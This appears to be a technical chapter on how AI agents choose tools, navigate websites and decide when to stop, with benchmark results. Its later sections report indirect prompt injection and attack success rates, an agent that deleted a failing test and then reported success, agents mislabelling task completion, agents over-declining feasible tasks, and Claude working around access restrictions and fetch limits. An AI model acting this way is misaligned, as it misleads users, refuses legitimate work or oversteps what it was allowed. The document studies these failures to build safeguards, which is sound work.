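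Anthropic's remedy was to let the model search the catalogue. The harness leaves most tool descriptions out of the context and gives the model a search tool, which takes about 500 tokens. If the model needs to open a pull request (a proposed change to a codebase), it searches for "github" and the harness adds the few matching descriptions to the context. In one setup with more than 50 tools, this cut the tokens used before any work began from about 77,000 to 8,700, including the matches. Researchers had tried similar ideas earlier. For example, Hu and colleagues describe AnyTool, which narrowed a large tool library in stages before the model chose.

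On Anthropic's internal tests with large tool libraries, tool search raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 49% to 74%, and of the newer Opus 4.5 from 79.5% to 88.1%. It removed about half of the older model's errors and two fifths of the newer one's. The newer model without search still beat the older one with it, so better training had raised accuracy more than search had. Search also adds a step that can fail, since a model can't choose a tool that its query didn't find. A tool named `query_db_orders` with the description "Execute order query" is easy to miss. Anthropic advises keeping the three to five most-used tools always loaded, and expects little benefit from search for agents with fewer than ten tools.

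Tool results take up space in the context, as tool descriptions do. Suppose a manager asks which of 20 engineers exceeded their travel budget. With ordinary tool calls, the model requests each person's expenses in turn and has to add up more than 2,000 items in its context. In Anthropic's alternative, the model writes a short program that calls the tools, adds up the expenses and prints only the people over the limit, with each one's total and limit. On complex research tasks, this reduced average token use by 37%, from 43,588 to 27,297. The accuracy gains were smaller, for instance from 25.6% to 28.5% on an internal test of finding information. The only figures for 2026 are second-hand, from a blog post by the vendor GrowwStacks that credits Anthropic with 24% fewer input tokens and an 11% improvement in accuracy.

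A program like this also hides mistakes. Anthropic's sample program adds up everything the expenses tool returns for a person. If that included an office chair that shouldn't count, the total would be wrong, and the model could not detect the error because it would not have the separate expenses.

### With what arguments

After the router picked the calculator, Karpas and colleagues still had to turn the question into input the calculator could accept. They trained a model with 7 billion parameters to extract the numbers and the operation, using only single-digit sums. It then handled additions of up to nine digits without error, while GPT-3, working without a calculator, got 25.5% of four-digit additions right. Changes in wording caused more errors. A version trained on numbers written as digits got only 15.6% right when the test questions spelled them out, as in "twenty seven plus thirteen".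 Since the calculator makes no mistakes, every wrong answer came from extracting the wrong numbers or operation.

The agents of early 2023 had no such training. Their harnesses searched the model's text for a pattern, such as ReAct's `search[entity]` or AutoGPT's JSON form, but nothing forced the model to follow it. The parser could fail to find a command if the model wrote a polite sentence before the opening brace, left out a quotation mark, or added a comma after the last item. Developers wrote stricter prompts, repaired the output with extra software, or asked again until a reply parsed.

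Training on schemas helped but did not settle the matter. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reports that the GPT-4 of June 2023, the first one trained for function calling, matched complex schemas less than 40% of the time. A model from August 2024 with more training reached 93%. To get to 100%, OpenAI added constrained decoding, which changes how the software picks each token. It converts the schema into a grammar, works out after every token which ones could legally come next, and sets the probability of all others to zero:

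p′(v) = p(v) / Σ p(u) for a valid token v, with the sum over all valid tokens u, and p′(v) = 0 otherwise

A model filling in the unit for `get_current_weather` might give probabilities of 0.5 to Celsius, 0.2 to Fahrenheit and 0.3 to Kelvin. The schema doesn't allow Kelvin, so the probabilities become 0.71, 0.29 and 0. The call will parse, but if the user asked for Kelvin, it will be wrong and its format won't reveal the error. OpenAI warns that the values can still contain mistakes. Ted Sanders of OpenAI, quoted by Willison, says failures become rarer but "more catastrophic", because a confused model can get stuck producing valid output in a loop.

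Much of what a model needs to know to call a tool doesn't fit in a schema. A schema for support tickets can require the due date to be text without specifying whether to write "Nov 6, 2024" or "2024-11-06". It can list four levels of priority without defining which bugs are critical. Anthropic lets developers add sample calls to a tool's description, which raised accuracy on complex arguments from 72% to 90% in its tests.

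Some arguments come from earlier results, and the model has to copy them exactly. The Model Context Protocol has relied on this more since July 2026, when a revision removed sessions to make servers easier for companies to run at scale (McCaffrey, 2026, *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*). For example, a shop's server can no longer use the connection to keep track of each customer's basket. It returns a basket number, and the model must include that number in every later call.

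### When a call fails

Toolformer could make only one call, so it could not try again after an error. AutoGPT put error messages into the next prompt, but the model often couldn't act on them. In the first years of the Model Context Protocol, some error messages never reached the model. *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors* (fredericbarthelet, 2025), a proposal to change the protocol, describes a flight-booking tool that accepts only future dates. A user gives a day and a month, and the model fills in 2024 as the year, although it is already August 2025. The date is correctly formatted, so the call satisfies the schema, but the server rejects it.

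The protocol had two kinds of error, and its rules on which to use for a bad argument were ambiguous. If the server reported a protocol error, the harness handled it and the model received no explanation of what was wrong with the date. In this situation, the coding tool Cursor typically sent the same request three times. If the server reported a tool execution error, the model received the text "Dates must be in the future. Current date is 08/08/2025" and could send a date in December 2025 instead. fredericbarthelet gives no success rates, but a model can hardly correct a mistake it has no information about. The protocol has since adopted the change, and under its rules harnesses should pass these errors to the model.

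### Function-calling tests

The best-known test of these decisions is *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao and colleagues, 2025). It checks many of the calls by their structure, without running them, which makes it practical to test thousands of functions. According to the documentation of EvalScope, a program for running such tests, the categories include picking one of several functions, making several calls at once, and recognising that no available function is relevant. In longer conversations, a function or an argument the model needs may be missing.

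Patil and colleagues found that the best models excelled at single calls but still had trouble with memory, long tasks and decisions that depend on earlier results. The fourth version of the test therefore gives most weight to those:

Overall = 0.4 × agentic + 0.3 × multi-turn + 0.1 × live + 0.1 × non-live + 0.1 × irrelevance

"Agentic" covers web search and memory, "live" means functions that users contributed, and "irrelevance" means calling no function when none fits. The top score among the 56 models in LLM Reference's *BFCL* is 77.5. A model could get that with 95% on the last three parts and 70% on the first two, so the total is a poor measure of any one decision. The leaderboard is also out of date. Berkeley last updated it in April 2026, and the models that lead other rankings at the end of the year have no score on it.

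The formula has no term for the number or price of calls, and none specifically for recovering from an error, though these matter to someone building an agent. A check on structure can confirm the function and its arguments, but not that a real service would have accepted them. A model that called a function in every case where none was relevant would lose only ten points.

### Signs of bad tool choice in a trajectory

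Someone whose agent has its own tools will learn more from its trajectories, where bad choices leave recognisable traces:

- A needless call returns something the context already contains, or something that no later step uses. Reading an unchanged file twice is a common case. Reading a file back after writing it is not, since that checks the work.
- An invented argument usually has no source earlier in the trajectory. AutoGPT's `daughter_preferences.txt` was one. A harness can search the context for every file name, customer number or email address in a call and flag those it doesn't find, except where the agent is creating something new.
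- A repeated failure shows up as the same tool with the same arguments straight after an error. This is reasonable if the service was briefly unavailable. Otherwise, the first thing to check is whether the error message reached the model and told it what to change.
- A wrong choice between similar tools may produce no error at all. If the agent posts a private reminder to a whole Slack channel, the tool reports success, and only a comparison with the user's request reveals the mistake.

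## Choosing which link to follow

A tool menu rarely has more than a few dozen entries, each with a description a developer wrote for the model. A web page offers more choices with less explanation. For *Mind2Web*, Deng, Gu and colleagues (2023) recorded people doing 2,350 tasks on 137 real websites. The average page had 1,135 elements, such as links, buttons and blocks of text. The average task took 7.3 actions, so an agent has to choose well several times in a row.

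The model also has to choose a link with little information, because it can read the label but not the page the link opens. The current page can change too, for example when a click opens a new menu or a cookie notice covers a button. An agent that opens the wrong article can go back, but one that places an order or deletes a record usually can't undo it.

### What the model receives

A harness can present a page in four main ways. It can send the HTML, which is the code the browser draws the page from, or the accessibility tree, a shorter outline that browsers maintain for screen readers. It can also send a screenshot, plain or with numbered boxes, called marks, drawn around the elements.

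*TimeWarp* (2026) shows the same link in two of these forms. In HTML it is `<a bid="8" href="/" visible="">Home</a>`, and in the accessibility tree it is `[8] link 'Home', clickable, visible`. The number lets the model answer with a short command such as `click('8')`, much as WebGPT's model chose numbered links. The HTML also includes the link's address, which the line in the tree omits.

A web page's HTML, accessibility tree and screenshot differ greatly in length. *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded* (Zheng, Gou and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a page that takes 1,445 tokens as a screenshot and 186,490 as HTML. *Read More, Think More* (Enomoto, Obara and colleagues, 2026) compares HTML and accessibility trees on WorkArena, a set of office tasks on the ServiceNow business platform.

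| Form | The model's answer | Tokens | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | Element number | About 57,000 a step on WorkArena | Inventing a number that isn't on the page |
| Accessibility tree | Element number | About 6,700 a step on WorkArena | Missing an unlabelled element, or clicking one that something else covers |
| Screenshot with marks | Number of a mark | About 1,400 for the example page, plus any list of elements | Reading the wrong mark or inventing one |
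| Plain screenshot | Pixel coordinates | About 1,400 for the example page | Clicking beside the target |

Longer page text helped stronger models but hurt a small one. GPT-5.1 completed 55.8% of the WorkArena tasks with the accessibility tree and 73.3% with HTML, using more than eight times as many tokens. Claude Sonnet 4.6 also improved with HTML, from 52.4% to 67.0%, but the small open model gpt-oss-20b fell from 46.4% to 27.6%. Enomoto and colleagues counted failed actions and found that the small model named nonexistent elements much more often with HTML. The stronger models made fewer clicks on covered buttons, probably because the HTML in this experiment showed which element was on top. HTML helped most with sorting and filtering lists but made most models worse at filling in forms.

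Adding a screenshot to the tree used only about 700 more tokens and raised GPT-5.1's score to 59.7%. Including a record of how the page had changed over the last nine steps also added few tokens. With this record, GPT-5.1 scored 58.8%, the same as with all nine earlier pages in full, while using about a third of the tokens.

Accessibility trees also depend on how well a site's developers labelled its elements. *Building Browser Agents* (2025) notes that many commercial sites do not fully meet accessibility standards, so it recommends combining trees with screenshots. *Region4Web* (2026) points out that trees are also less informative when a page draws its content as a single image.

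A plain screenshot avoids this problem and works for any program with a screen. *OS-Omni* (2026), a test of agents on computers and phones, uses screenshots alone in its main results for that reason. But the model must then give precise coordinates for each click. The harness can return an error if a model names an element that doesn't exist, whereas a click that lands slightly to one side may press the neighbouring button without any error message.

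### Mind2Web's shortlist

In 2023 most models could not take in a whole page of HTML, so Deng and colleagues split the choice into two stages. After simple rules cut the average page from 1,135 elements to 580 by removing invisible and meaningless ones, a small language model with 86 million parameters scored each remaining element. Its input was the task, the previous actions, and the text and attributes of the element, its parent and its children. The 50 highest-scoring elements formed the shortlist.

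A larger language model then chose from the shortlist by answering multiple-choice questions, each offering five elements and a "None" option. The harness put the chosen elements into new groups of five and repeated the process until one element remained or the model had rejected them all. If the model picks an element from every group, this takes ten questions in the first round, two in the next and one in the last.

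Suppose a user asks an agent to return a pair of shoes to an online shop. On the account page, the link that starts a return is labelled "Order help". The scores below are invented.

| Rank | Element | Score | On the shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Returns policy" | 0.91 | Yes |
| 2 | "Return to home page" | 0.84 | Yes |
| 3 | "Women's shoes" | 0.80 | Yes |
| 50 | "Gift cards" | 0.08 | Yes |
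| 57 | "Order help" | 0.06 | No |

The larger model might know perfectly well that shops often put returns under "Order help", but that link is not among its options. The chance of choosing the right element is

P(right element) = P(on the shortlist) × P(chosen, if on the shortlist)

and here the first factor is zero. If the model answers "None" every time, running the ranker again doesn't help, because the task and the previous actions are the same and so the order will be too. The agent might still find another route through the returns policy, but it can't take this link at this step.

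In Deng and colleagues' tests, the shortlist included the right element in 88.9% of steps on familiar websites and 85.3% on new ones. If misses were independent, even a perfect second stage would complete a seven-step task only 44% of the time on familiar sites (0.889⁷) and 33% on new ones. The best second-stage model got 52.0% of steps right on familiar sites and 38.9% on new ones, and completed only about 5% of tasks on either.

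Shortlists matter less now that models can read whole pages, and the WorkArena results suggest that strong models benefit from doing so. But *Efficient GUI Agents* (2026) reports that raw page code can reach 800,000 tokens, and developers still filter pages to save money. Any filter applied before the model reads the page can remove the right link, just as a shortlist can. A simple precaution is to let the model request the full page when nothing on the shortlist fits.

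### Naming the action and finding it on the page

An agent may choose the right action and still apply it to the wrong element on the page. Grounding is the step that converts a description such as "click the search button" into an operation on a particular element. Zheng and colleagues measured how much grounding mattered using SeeAct, an agent that gave GPT-4V a screenshot and asked it to describe the next action in words.

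On 90 tasks on live websites, SeeAct completed 51.1% when people found the element that GPT-4V had described. With the best automatic method, it completed 37.8%. That method used Mind2Web's ranker and then asked GPT-4V to choose from the shortlisted elements in text form. The gap was wider on single steps from recorded tasks:

| How SeeAct located the element | Steps correct |
|---|---|
| A person found it | 62–65% |
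| GPT-4V chose from a list in text form | 33–42% |
| GPT-4V chose a numbered mark on the screenshot | 14–24% |
| Software searched for the element's text and type | 12–19% |

Zheng and colleagues examined 100 cases in which GPT-4V had described the right action but chosen the wrong mark. In 54%, the right element had no mark, and GPT-4V made up a number instead of answering that no mark matched. These errors were partly due to the shortlist problem, since only elements on the ranker's shortlist were marked. In the other 46%, GPT-4V found the element but matched it with the wrong number.

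These figures describe a model from 2023. Enomoto and colleagues found that grounding errors persisted in 2026, but that stronger models avoid many of them when the page text is detailed enough.

The recorded tasks also made agents look worse than they were. SeeAct's best automatic method completed 3.3% of whole tasks on recorded pages but 37.8% on live ones, mainly because only the recorded route to the goal counted as correct. *ScribeAgent* (2024) describes a smaller version of this problem, in which Mind2Web's scoring rejected elements that did exactly the same thing as the recorded one. More than one link is often right, so checking whether the agent reaches the goal is a better test.

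### Following one path or searching several

Most agents follow a single path, taking whichever action looks best at each step. If a link turns out to be wrong, the model itself has to detect the mistake and navigate back. In tree search, the harness instead tries several actions from the same page, compares the results and continues from the most promising one.

Koh, McAleer and colleagues (2024), in *Tree Search for Language Model Agents*, used a form called best-first search. The harness keeps a list of pages it has reached but not yet examined, called the frontier, and repeats these steps:

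1. It takes the page with the highest priority from the frontier and returns the browser to it.
2. A value function estimates how close this page is to completing the task. If the score is the highest so far, the harness records the page as the best one.
3. If the score passes a threshold, or the harness has examined 20 pages, the search ends and the agent goes to the best page.
4. Otherwise, the model suggests a next action 20 times. The harness tries the five most common suggestions and adds the resulting pages to the frontier, up to five actions deep. Their priority is the score of the page they came from, since scoring each one immediately would require more backtracking.

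The value function was GPT-4o with a different prompt. It received the task, the screenshots and actions so far, and the current address, and judged whether the attempt had succeeded (1), was on the right track (0.5) or had failed (0). Koh and colleagues averaged 20 such judgements:

v = (x₁ + x₂ + … + x₂₀) / 20

Four successes, ten on the right track and six failures would give (4 + 5 + 0) / 20 = 0.45.

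In one example, the agent had to add two kinds of canned fruit from the same brand to a comparison list. Without search, it added the first, returned to the home page and got lost. With search, it abandoned unproductive branches and found the second item by typing a query.

Search raised GPT-4o's success rate from 15.0% to 19.2% on WebArena, a set of tasks on working copies of popular websites, and from 18.9% to 26.4% on a version that requires understanding images. The quality of the value function made a large difference. On 200 of the visual tasks, the agent completed 24.5% without search, 28.5% when the value function used one judgement, and 37.0% when it averaged 20. Replacing the value function with the benchmark's own check of success raised this to 43.5%, so even with a perfect check, the search failed to reach the goal within its limits in more than half the tasks.

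Searching 20 pages requires up to 20 times as many model calls as following one path. Backtracking adds more time. The browser's back button can lose text that the agent has typed or its position on the page, so Koh and colleagues reset the whole website and repeated every action that led to the page they wanted. Returning to a page four clicks deep took a reset and four actions.

### The trouble with live websites

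Nobody can reset a public website after each mistake. Trying five buttons to find the best one is also dangerous if one of them places an order. Koh and colleagues suggested blocking such actions with a classifier, or training a model to predict what a click would do so that the agent could search simulated pages.

*WebOperator* (Dihan, Hashem and colleagues, 2025) adapts tree search to real web pages. Its harness tries reversible actions first and puts off those that might change something permanently. To go back, it opens a second browser tab, jumps to the nearest page with a stable address and repeats only the actions that followed. At each step it compares the page with a saved copy, and if they differ, it stops trying to go back and leaves the main tab unchanged. After a permanent change, it discards all earlier pages and starts a new search from the current one.

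The harness identifies risky actions with simple rules. Before a click, it treats most buttons as risky and links as safe. After the click, it checks whether the browser only requested data or also sent some to be stored. Only about 37% of the actions flagged in advance made permanent changes. The rules can also miss risky actions, since a "Log out" link that works through an ordinary page request would pass both checks.

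Dihan and colleagues tested the parts of their system on 155 WebArena tasks with GPT-4o:

| Version | Tasks completed | Actions generated per task |
|---|---|---|
| One path, with checks for invalid actions | 53.55% | 8.67 |
| Several varied suggestions per step, no tree search | 54.84% | 25.30 |
| Plain tree search added | 51.61% | 24.79 |
| Full system | 60.00% | 31.34 |

Plain search reduced the number of tasks the agent completed, but only by five. The full system completed ten more tasks than the checked single path and generated over three times as many actions. Most of its gain over plain search came from better rules for choosing the next action, while the second browser tab added two tasks. Dihan and colleagues warn that the saved copies may never match on sites that change constantly, in which case the agent still follows a single path.

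Simulating pages would avoid both the resets and the accidental orders. Zheng and colleagues had already found examples in which GPT-4V correctly predicted what a click would do. Dihan and colleagues thought such predictions could identify permanent changes more accurately than their rules, but chose the rules because these needed less computation. A simulated page can be wrong, and only the real page shows today's price and whether an item is in stock. For a live site, checking actions before carrying them out is the improvement to try first because it needs less computation. In Dihan and colleagues' tests, it raised the success rate from 49.03% to 53.55% and slightly reduced the number of actions.

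### Instructions planted in pages

The agent's prompt contains both the user's request and text from web pages, so someone who can put text on a page can include instructions for the agent, such as to open another link or reveal private data. This is called indirect prompt injection. Anthropic points out that these instructions could be in any page, embedded document or advertisement, and that a browser agent can do a lot of harm because it can fill in forms and download files.

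Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report the most extensive recent measurements in *BrowseSafe++*, published in October. They collected more than 32,000 pages with planted instructions that a working browser agent had encountered over the previous year, and tested seven models on 1,024 tasks. Used as found, the instructions succeeded in 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks. When software revised them in response to the agent's behaviour, with up to 64 attempts per task, the rate rose to 30.66% for Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% for GPT-5.5 and up to 95.41% for the other models. Attacks that had to change something other than the agent's answer succeeded less often, at 7.90% for Sonnet 5 and 28.52% for GPT-5.5.

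Other tests have produced much lower figures. Saban (2026), in *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, tried handwritten attacks in 140 browser runs against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and none succeeded. Saban attributes the high rates in other work largely to automatically optimised wording, which is consistent with the jump Chen and colleagues found. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded against Claude Opus 5 in 129 of Anthropic's browser scenarios. Chen and colleagues did not run their revised attacks against that model, so the two results can't be compared directly.

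Asking a model to look for planted instructions is not enough protection. In 74.15% of the cases where a model followed a planted instruction, the same model identified it as an attack in a separate test. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the general-purpose models at detecting attacks, wrongly flagged about 14% of harmless pages. A developer can limit the damage by having the harness require the user's approval before the agent sends data, spends money or deletes anything, whatever the page contains.

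## Deciding when to stop

The model usually chooses when to stop, just as it chooses a search or a click, but a harness that requires the user's approval makes the agent stop before a risky step. Stopping too early gives the user a wrong or unfinished result, while carrying on too long wastes money and sometimes does damage.

### Five endings

The task of saving AutoGPT's release date in `release.txt` could end in any of these ways:

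| Ending | What the trajectory shows | In the small task |
|---|---|---|
| Done and right | An observation confirms the result before the closing message | The agent reads the file back and finds the right date |
| Done and wrong | An equally confident closing message, but no observation supports it, or an earlier one contradicts it | The file holds the date of a later version |
| Given up too early | A claim that the task is impossible after one or two failures, with obvious options untried | One search fails, and the agent reports that no date exists |
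| Never ending | Repeated calls, or more work after the answer is complete | The agent keeps opening pages that give the same date |
| Stopped to ask, or at a limit | A question to the user, or a notice from the harness, often with work unfinished | The agent asks which release the user means, or runs out of steps before writing the file |

An agent's closing message alone doesn't show whether its result is right. *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (Wang, Wang and Wu, 2026) gives an example from τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents. The task required a connection speed of at least 200 megabits per second. The last measurement was 27.5, but the model called `done()` and the harness ended the run.

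*Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) defines premature termination as stopping before the output meets the task's requirements, which covers both wrong results and giving up. It defines a termination miss as any reasoning or tool call after the final answer. These extra steps are easy to find in a trajectory, but identifying premature termination requires judging what the user wanted.

### When another step is worth taking

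An agent should continue while the expected gain from another step exceeds its cost. If a right answer is worth V points, the agent's current answer has probability p of being right, and one more step would raise that to p′ at a cost of c points, the rule is

continue if V × (p′ − p) > c

Suppose a right answer is worth 100 points and a wrong one is worth nothing. The agent's answer is 70% likely to be right, and another search would raise this to 74% but use money and time worth 5 points. The expected gain is 100 × (0.74 − 0.70) = 4 points, so the agent should stop. If the money and time were worth 3 points, it should continue. The agent should ignore the money and time it has already spent.

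An agent that looks only one step ahead can stop too early. Opening a list of documents may leave the chance of a correct answer at 70%, while reading one of them would raise it to 85%. Together, the two steps gain 15 points against a penalty of 10, so they are worth taking even though the first gains nothing by itself. The agent therefore has to compare answering now with the best sequence of further steps.

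Wrong answers can also do harm. If one costs L points and declining to answer costs nothing, the agent should answer only if

p > L / (V + L)

If a right answer gains V = 100 points and a wrong one loses L = 300, the agent should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. An answer that is 70% likely to be right is worth 100 × 0.70 − 300 × 0.30 = −20 points on average, so the agent should decline or ask for help. Another search would be useful only if its result could raise the probability above 75%.

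The arithmetic is easy, but a language model has to estimate the probabilities and costs from the text in its context. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well five models could do this. The researchers recorded each agent's complete attempts, then replayed each attempt up to every intermediate step and asked the same model to give a range for how much more it would need to spend, or to say that the task had become impossible. The tasks were solving a box-pushing puzzle, answering questions that required searching, repairing software and managing a simulated warehouse.

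In all twenty combinations of model and task, the models underestimated how much more of the budget they would need more often than they overestimated it. The weaker models were more optimistic. In attempts that eventually failed, the models still put the chance of success above 70% after using 60% of the budget, and recognised the failure only in the last fifth. On the search questions, three of the five models scored zero for detecting failing attempts. Success rates correlated only weakly with the quality of the estimates (r ≈ 0.35).

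Training helps with some of this. After fine-tuning, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, predicted whether an attempt could still succeed with about 90% accuracy, up from 25.5%. Estimating the remaining cost was harder. After further training by RL, the model's estimated ranges contained the true cost at most 47% of the time.

### Limits on steps and cost

The simplest safeguard is a limit on steps, tokens, money or time, which the harness enforces regardless of what the model writes. WebGPT, for example, capped the number of browsing actions. A limit ensures that the run ends and caps its cost, but it doesn't depend on the agent's progress. It can therefore stop an agent just before the last step, or let it continue a hopeless task until it reaches the limit.

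A sensible limit also depends on the model. On SWE-bench, a set of real software problems from GitHub, Lin and colleagues allowed each model up to 160 turns. Claude Opus 4.7 used 12 on average and Qwen3 235B used 63, so a limit of 30 would probably cut off many more of Qwen's attempts. Developers can base the limit on the lengths of past successful runs and have the harness warn the model shortly before it reaches the limit, so it can save its work and list what remains.

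Stopping runs that appear hopeless before they reach the limit saves tokens. When Lin and colleagues ended each attempt as soon as the model labeled the task impossible, they saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failed attempts. The success rate fell by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points, because some stopped attempts would have succeeded.

Whether it is worth stopping agents earlier to save tokens depends on the value of a completed task. Suppose 40 of 100 tasks fail, each failure uses 100,000 tokens, and a million tokens cost $5. Halving the tokens spent on failures saves $10. If the same rule also turns three successes into failures, the developer saves $3.33 for each task lost. That might suit a service that answers routine, low-value questions, but it is unlikely to suit one that repairs software.

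In *Doomed from the Start*, Ruan, Huang and colleagues (2026) train probes, simple classifiers that can predict failure from the model's internal activations as early as the first round. The developer chooses what share of the eventually successful attempts must survive all the checks. With a target of 90%, checking over several early rounds saved 1.5 to 8.8 times as much computation as the best single check. That target still allows the checks to stop one in ten of the attempts that would have succeeded, and the method requires access to the model's internals, which most companies don't give their customers.

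A stopped run may still contain useful work. *AgentStop* (2026), a paper on saving energy on consumer devices, suggests restarting from a saved point with a different prompt, passing the reasoning to another model, or combining partial results from several attempts.

### Detecting repeated actions

A simple loop detector would have caught the overnight AutoGPT runs that repeated themselves. The harness records each tool name and its arguments, and intervenes when the same call appears, say, three times. This takes almost no computation and doesn't rely on the model to detect the repetition.

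An exact comparison misses repetition that is worded differently, such as BabyAGI's two tasks to research the average wind speed. It can also stop useful repetition. For example, an agent that checks every minute whether a long test run has finished makes the same call each time, and only the last observation is different. Comparing the observations as well as the calls helps, though an unchanged result may mean the agent has to wait longer.

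Even when an agent really is in a loop, it may still be able to finish the task. Liu (2026), in *When May an Agent Stop?*, built 36 test cases in which an agent had repeated a call but still had another way forward. They were among 288 faulty cases, and the right decision in all 288 was to continue. An existing rule-based critic, a program that judges whether a run should end, declared exactly 36 cases stuck. A better first response is to tell the model that it is repeating itself and suggest a different action. The run should end only if the repetition continues.

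### An explicit finish action

The original BabyAGI had no stopping condition, so the user had to stop it or pay for more calls. According to a 2023 description of the early agents by Taskade, a software company, Nakajima's successor to it, BabyBeeAGI, could stop once it had completed its task. ReAct already had a `finish[answer]` action that ended the run, and in most current harnesses a message without a tool call does the same.

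A finish action works for any task and lets the model use everything in its context. But the harness then relies on the model's account of its own progress. Wang and colleagues measured how accurate such accounts are by requiring agents on τ²-bench to end each message to a customer with a tag. The tag had to show whether the agent was still gathering information, was ready to act, had changed something without finishing, or had completed the task. Software determined the correct tag from the state of the simulated phone system.

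GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.5 chose the correct stage tag more than 90% of the time before acting and 87% to 89% of the time after completing the task, but only 6% to 12% of the time mid-task. Most of the wrong tags named a stage the agent had already passed. Among the models that did worst mid-task, however, 10% to 18% of the wrong tags marked the task complete too soon.

Newer models had the opposite weakness. Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Astra tagged the stage correctly 74% to 100% of the time in mid-task, but only 48% to 64% once the task was complete. When they were wrong about a completed task, they always reported an earlier stage, so a harness that relied on their tags would have kept those tasks running. (The GPT-6 Astra figures ignore a formatting problem that made all its tags invalid under the strict rules.) Wang and colleagues conclude that a harness should not decide whether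 to continue from the model's reports alone.

False claims of completion also occur in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), from the research organisation Transluce, used a language model to judge real coding sessions. In one, the agent had to convert a set of integration tests, which check that the parts of a program work together. It deleted a failing test, noted this in its reasoning, and then told the user "Integration Tests Converted ✅". The summary, which was the part of the trajectory the user was most likely to read, did not mention the deletion.

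The judge found severe overselling of this general kind in about 86 of 4,788 public sessions (1.8%). "Severe" meant that the behaviour either was blatant and persistent or had serious consequences. The rate in Transluce's own sessions was 0.1%. Zhang warns against comparing models on these data, because people used different models for different work.

### Self-review and outside checks

Developers can ask the model to review its work before the run ends. Hu and colleagues describe several ways to do this. In Self-Refine, a model criticises and revises its own output, while in Reflexion it writes down what went wrong in a failed attempt and uses the notes in the next one. CRITIC has the model check its claims with a search engine or another tool. Self-review takes little compute and can catch an omitted requirement, but without new evidence the model may repeat its original mistake.

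Liu compared several ways of approving an agent's decision to finish, using 36 sound cases and 288 faulty ones. The recorded tool results fully supported the sound cases. The faulty cases came from the same tasks but contained a deliberate error, such as a missing part of the answer, figures for the wrong company or dates, or a correct value that the agent had altered after retrieving it.

| What approves the decision to finish | Faulty cases approved, of 288 | Sound cases refused, of 36 |
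|---|---|---|
| The model's completion signal | 252 | 0 |
| A self-check | 252 | 0 |
| A separate model with the full trajectory | 56 | 18 |
| A program that checks the evidence | 0 | 0 |

The self-check approved as many faulty cases as the completion signal alone did. A separate model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, given the full trajectory, caught most of the faulty cases but also rejected half of the sound ones. A stronger model might do better.

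The program in the last row requires evidence for every part of the answer. Suppose the task is to report a shop's total sales for March. The agent has to submit the total, the recorded database results used to calculate it, and the operation that produced it (a sum). The program checks that those results exist, came from successful calls, and cover the right shop and month. It then recalculates the sum. If any check fails, the agent receives the reason and the run continues.

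In live runs that started from an incomplete state, the evidence-checking program allowed no premature endings in 66 attempts, while an existing controller allowed 40. Agents using the program also completed slightly more tasks with proper support, 97 out of 132 compared with 92. Each attempt took an average of 0.9 more turns and 4,653 more tokens, which added about a quarter of a cent to its cost.

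These results come from small synthetic tasks, and Liu designed both the checks and most of the faults. The method also depends on someone listing the requirements correctly in advance. If the list leaves out the currency, an answer in the wrong currency passes. Software tests also cover only what their author thought to check, and an agent may get them to pass by cheating. For a market report or a travel plan, it may be impossible to write a complete list of requirements.

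These stopping methods work best together. When the model proposes to finish, the harness runs whatever checks are available and returns any failures to the model as observations. A step limit is still necessary in case the model can never satisfy the checks.

### Declining and asking

Some tasks are impossible. A shop may not sell the product, or the user may have asked about a record that doesn't exist. An agent that has no way to report that a task is impossible has to invent an answer or search until it reaches a limit.

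Allowing a model to decline tasks can make it give up too easily. In 2023 Shuyan Zhou and colleagues, who created WebArena, told a GPT-4 agent that it could declare a task impossible, and it did so for more than half of the feasible tasks. Without that instruction, it completed more tasks overall but recognised fewer of the impossible ones. The models in Lin and colleagues' tests mostly made the opposite mistake of continuing too long, but the tasks and prompts were different, so this isn't evidence of a steady trend.

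One remedy is to require evidence when an agent gives up, just as when it claims to have finished. In some of Liu's tasks, the data is missing, and the program accepts a statement saying so only if the recorded results support it. Before accepting "impossible", a harness could likewise require the agent to list the searches or pages it tried. According to Liu, the 2026 paper *Agentic Abstention* treats answering, gathering more information and declining as choices the agent faces repeatedly during a task. This is close to the stopping rule above.

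Asking the user is often better than declining or guessing, especially when the missing information is the user's preference. The rule for taking another step applies here too, except that the agent must consider the user's time. It is worth interrupting the user to ask which of two accounts to charge, but rarely to ask which search engine to use.

### Carrying on past a restriction

An agent should keep trying when a link is broken or a search returns nothing, but it should stop when the obstacle is a rule, such as a login requirement or an instruction not to submit a form. An agent that has learned mainly to complete tasks may try to get around the rule too.

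Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published in October, describes four kinds of case involving Claude:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have
- working around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee
- using URL-shortening services to get around limits in its page-fetching tool

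Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic found that the cases had minimal real-world impact. In one incident, which Anderson (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, the model should have stopped just before submitting forms to a government website but submitted them, though every earlier step may have been correct.

In a separate assessment of more serious cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic found that the models never deviated from trying to solve their assigned exercises, and in some cases tried to stop. This suggests that the models were too persistent at an assigned task, rather than pursuing a separate aim.

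Anthropic responded by cutting off internet access for all its evaluations until it could guarantee control of its agents, according to Europa Press' *Anthropic desconecta de internet sus evaluaciones de IA* (2026). This protects real websites from tests, but it doesn't help customers whose agents need the live web. For them, the harness has to enforce the restriction itself, as it does against planted instructions. It can also return a more explicit error message. An agent could take "Access denied" for a temporary fault, but "The user has not authorised this site; stop and report" gives it much less reason to try again.

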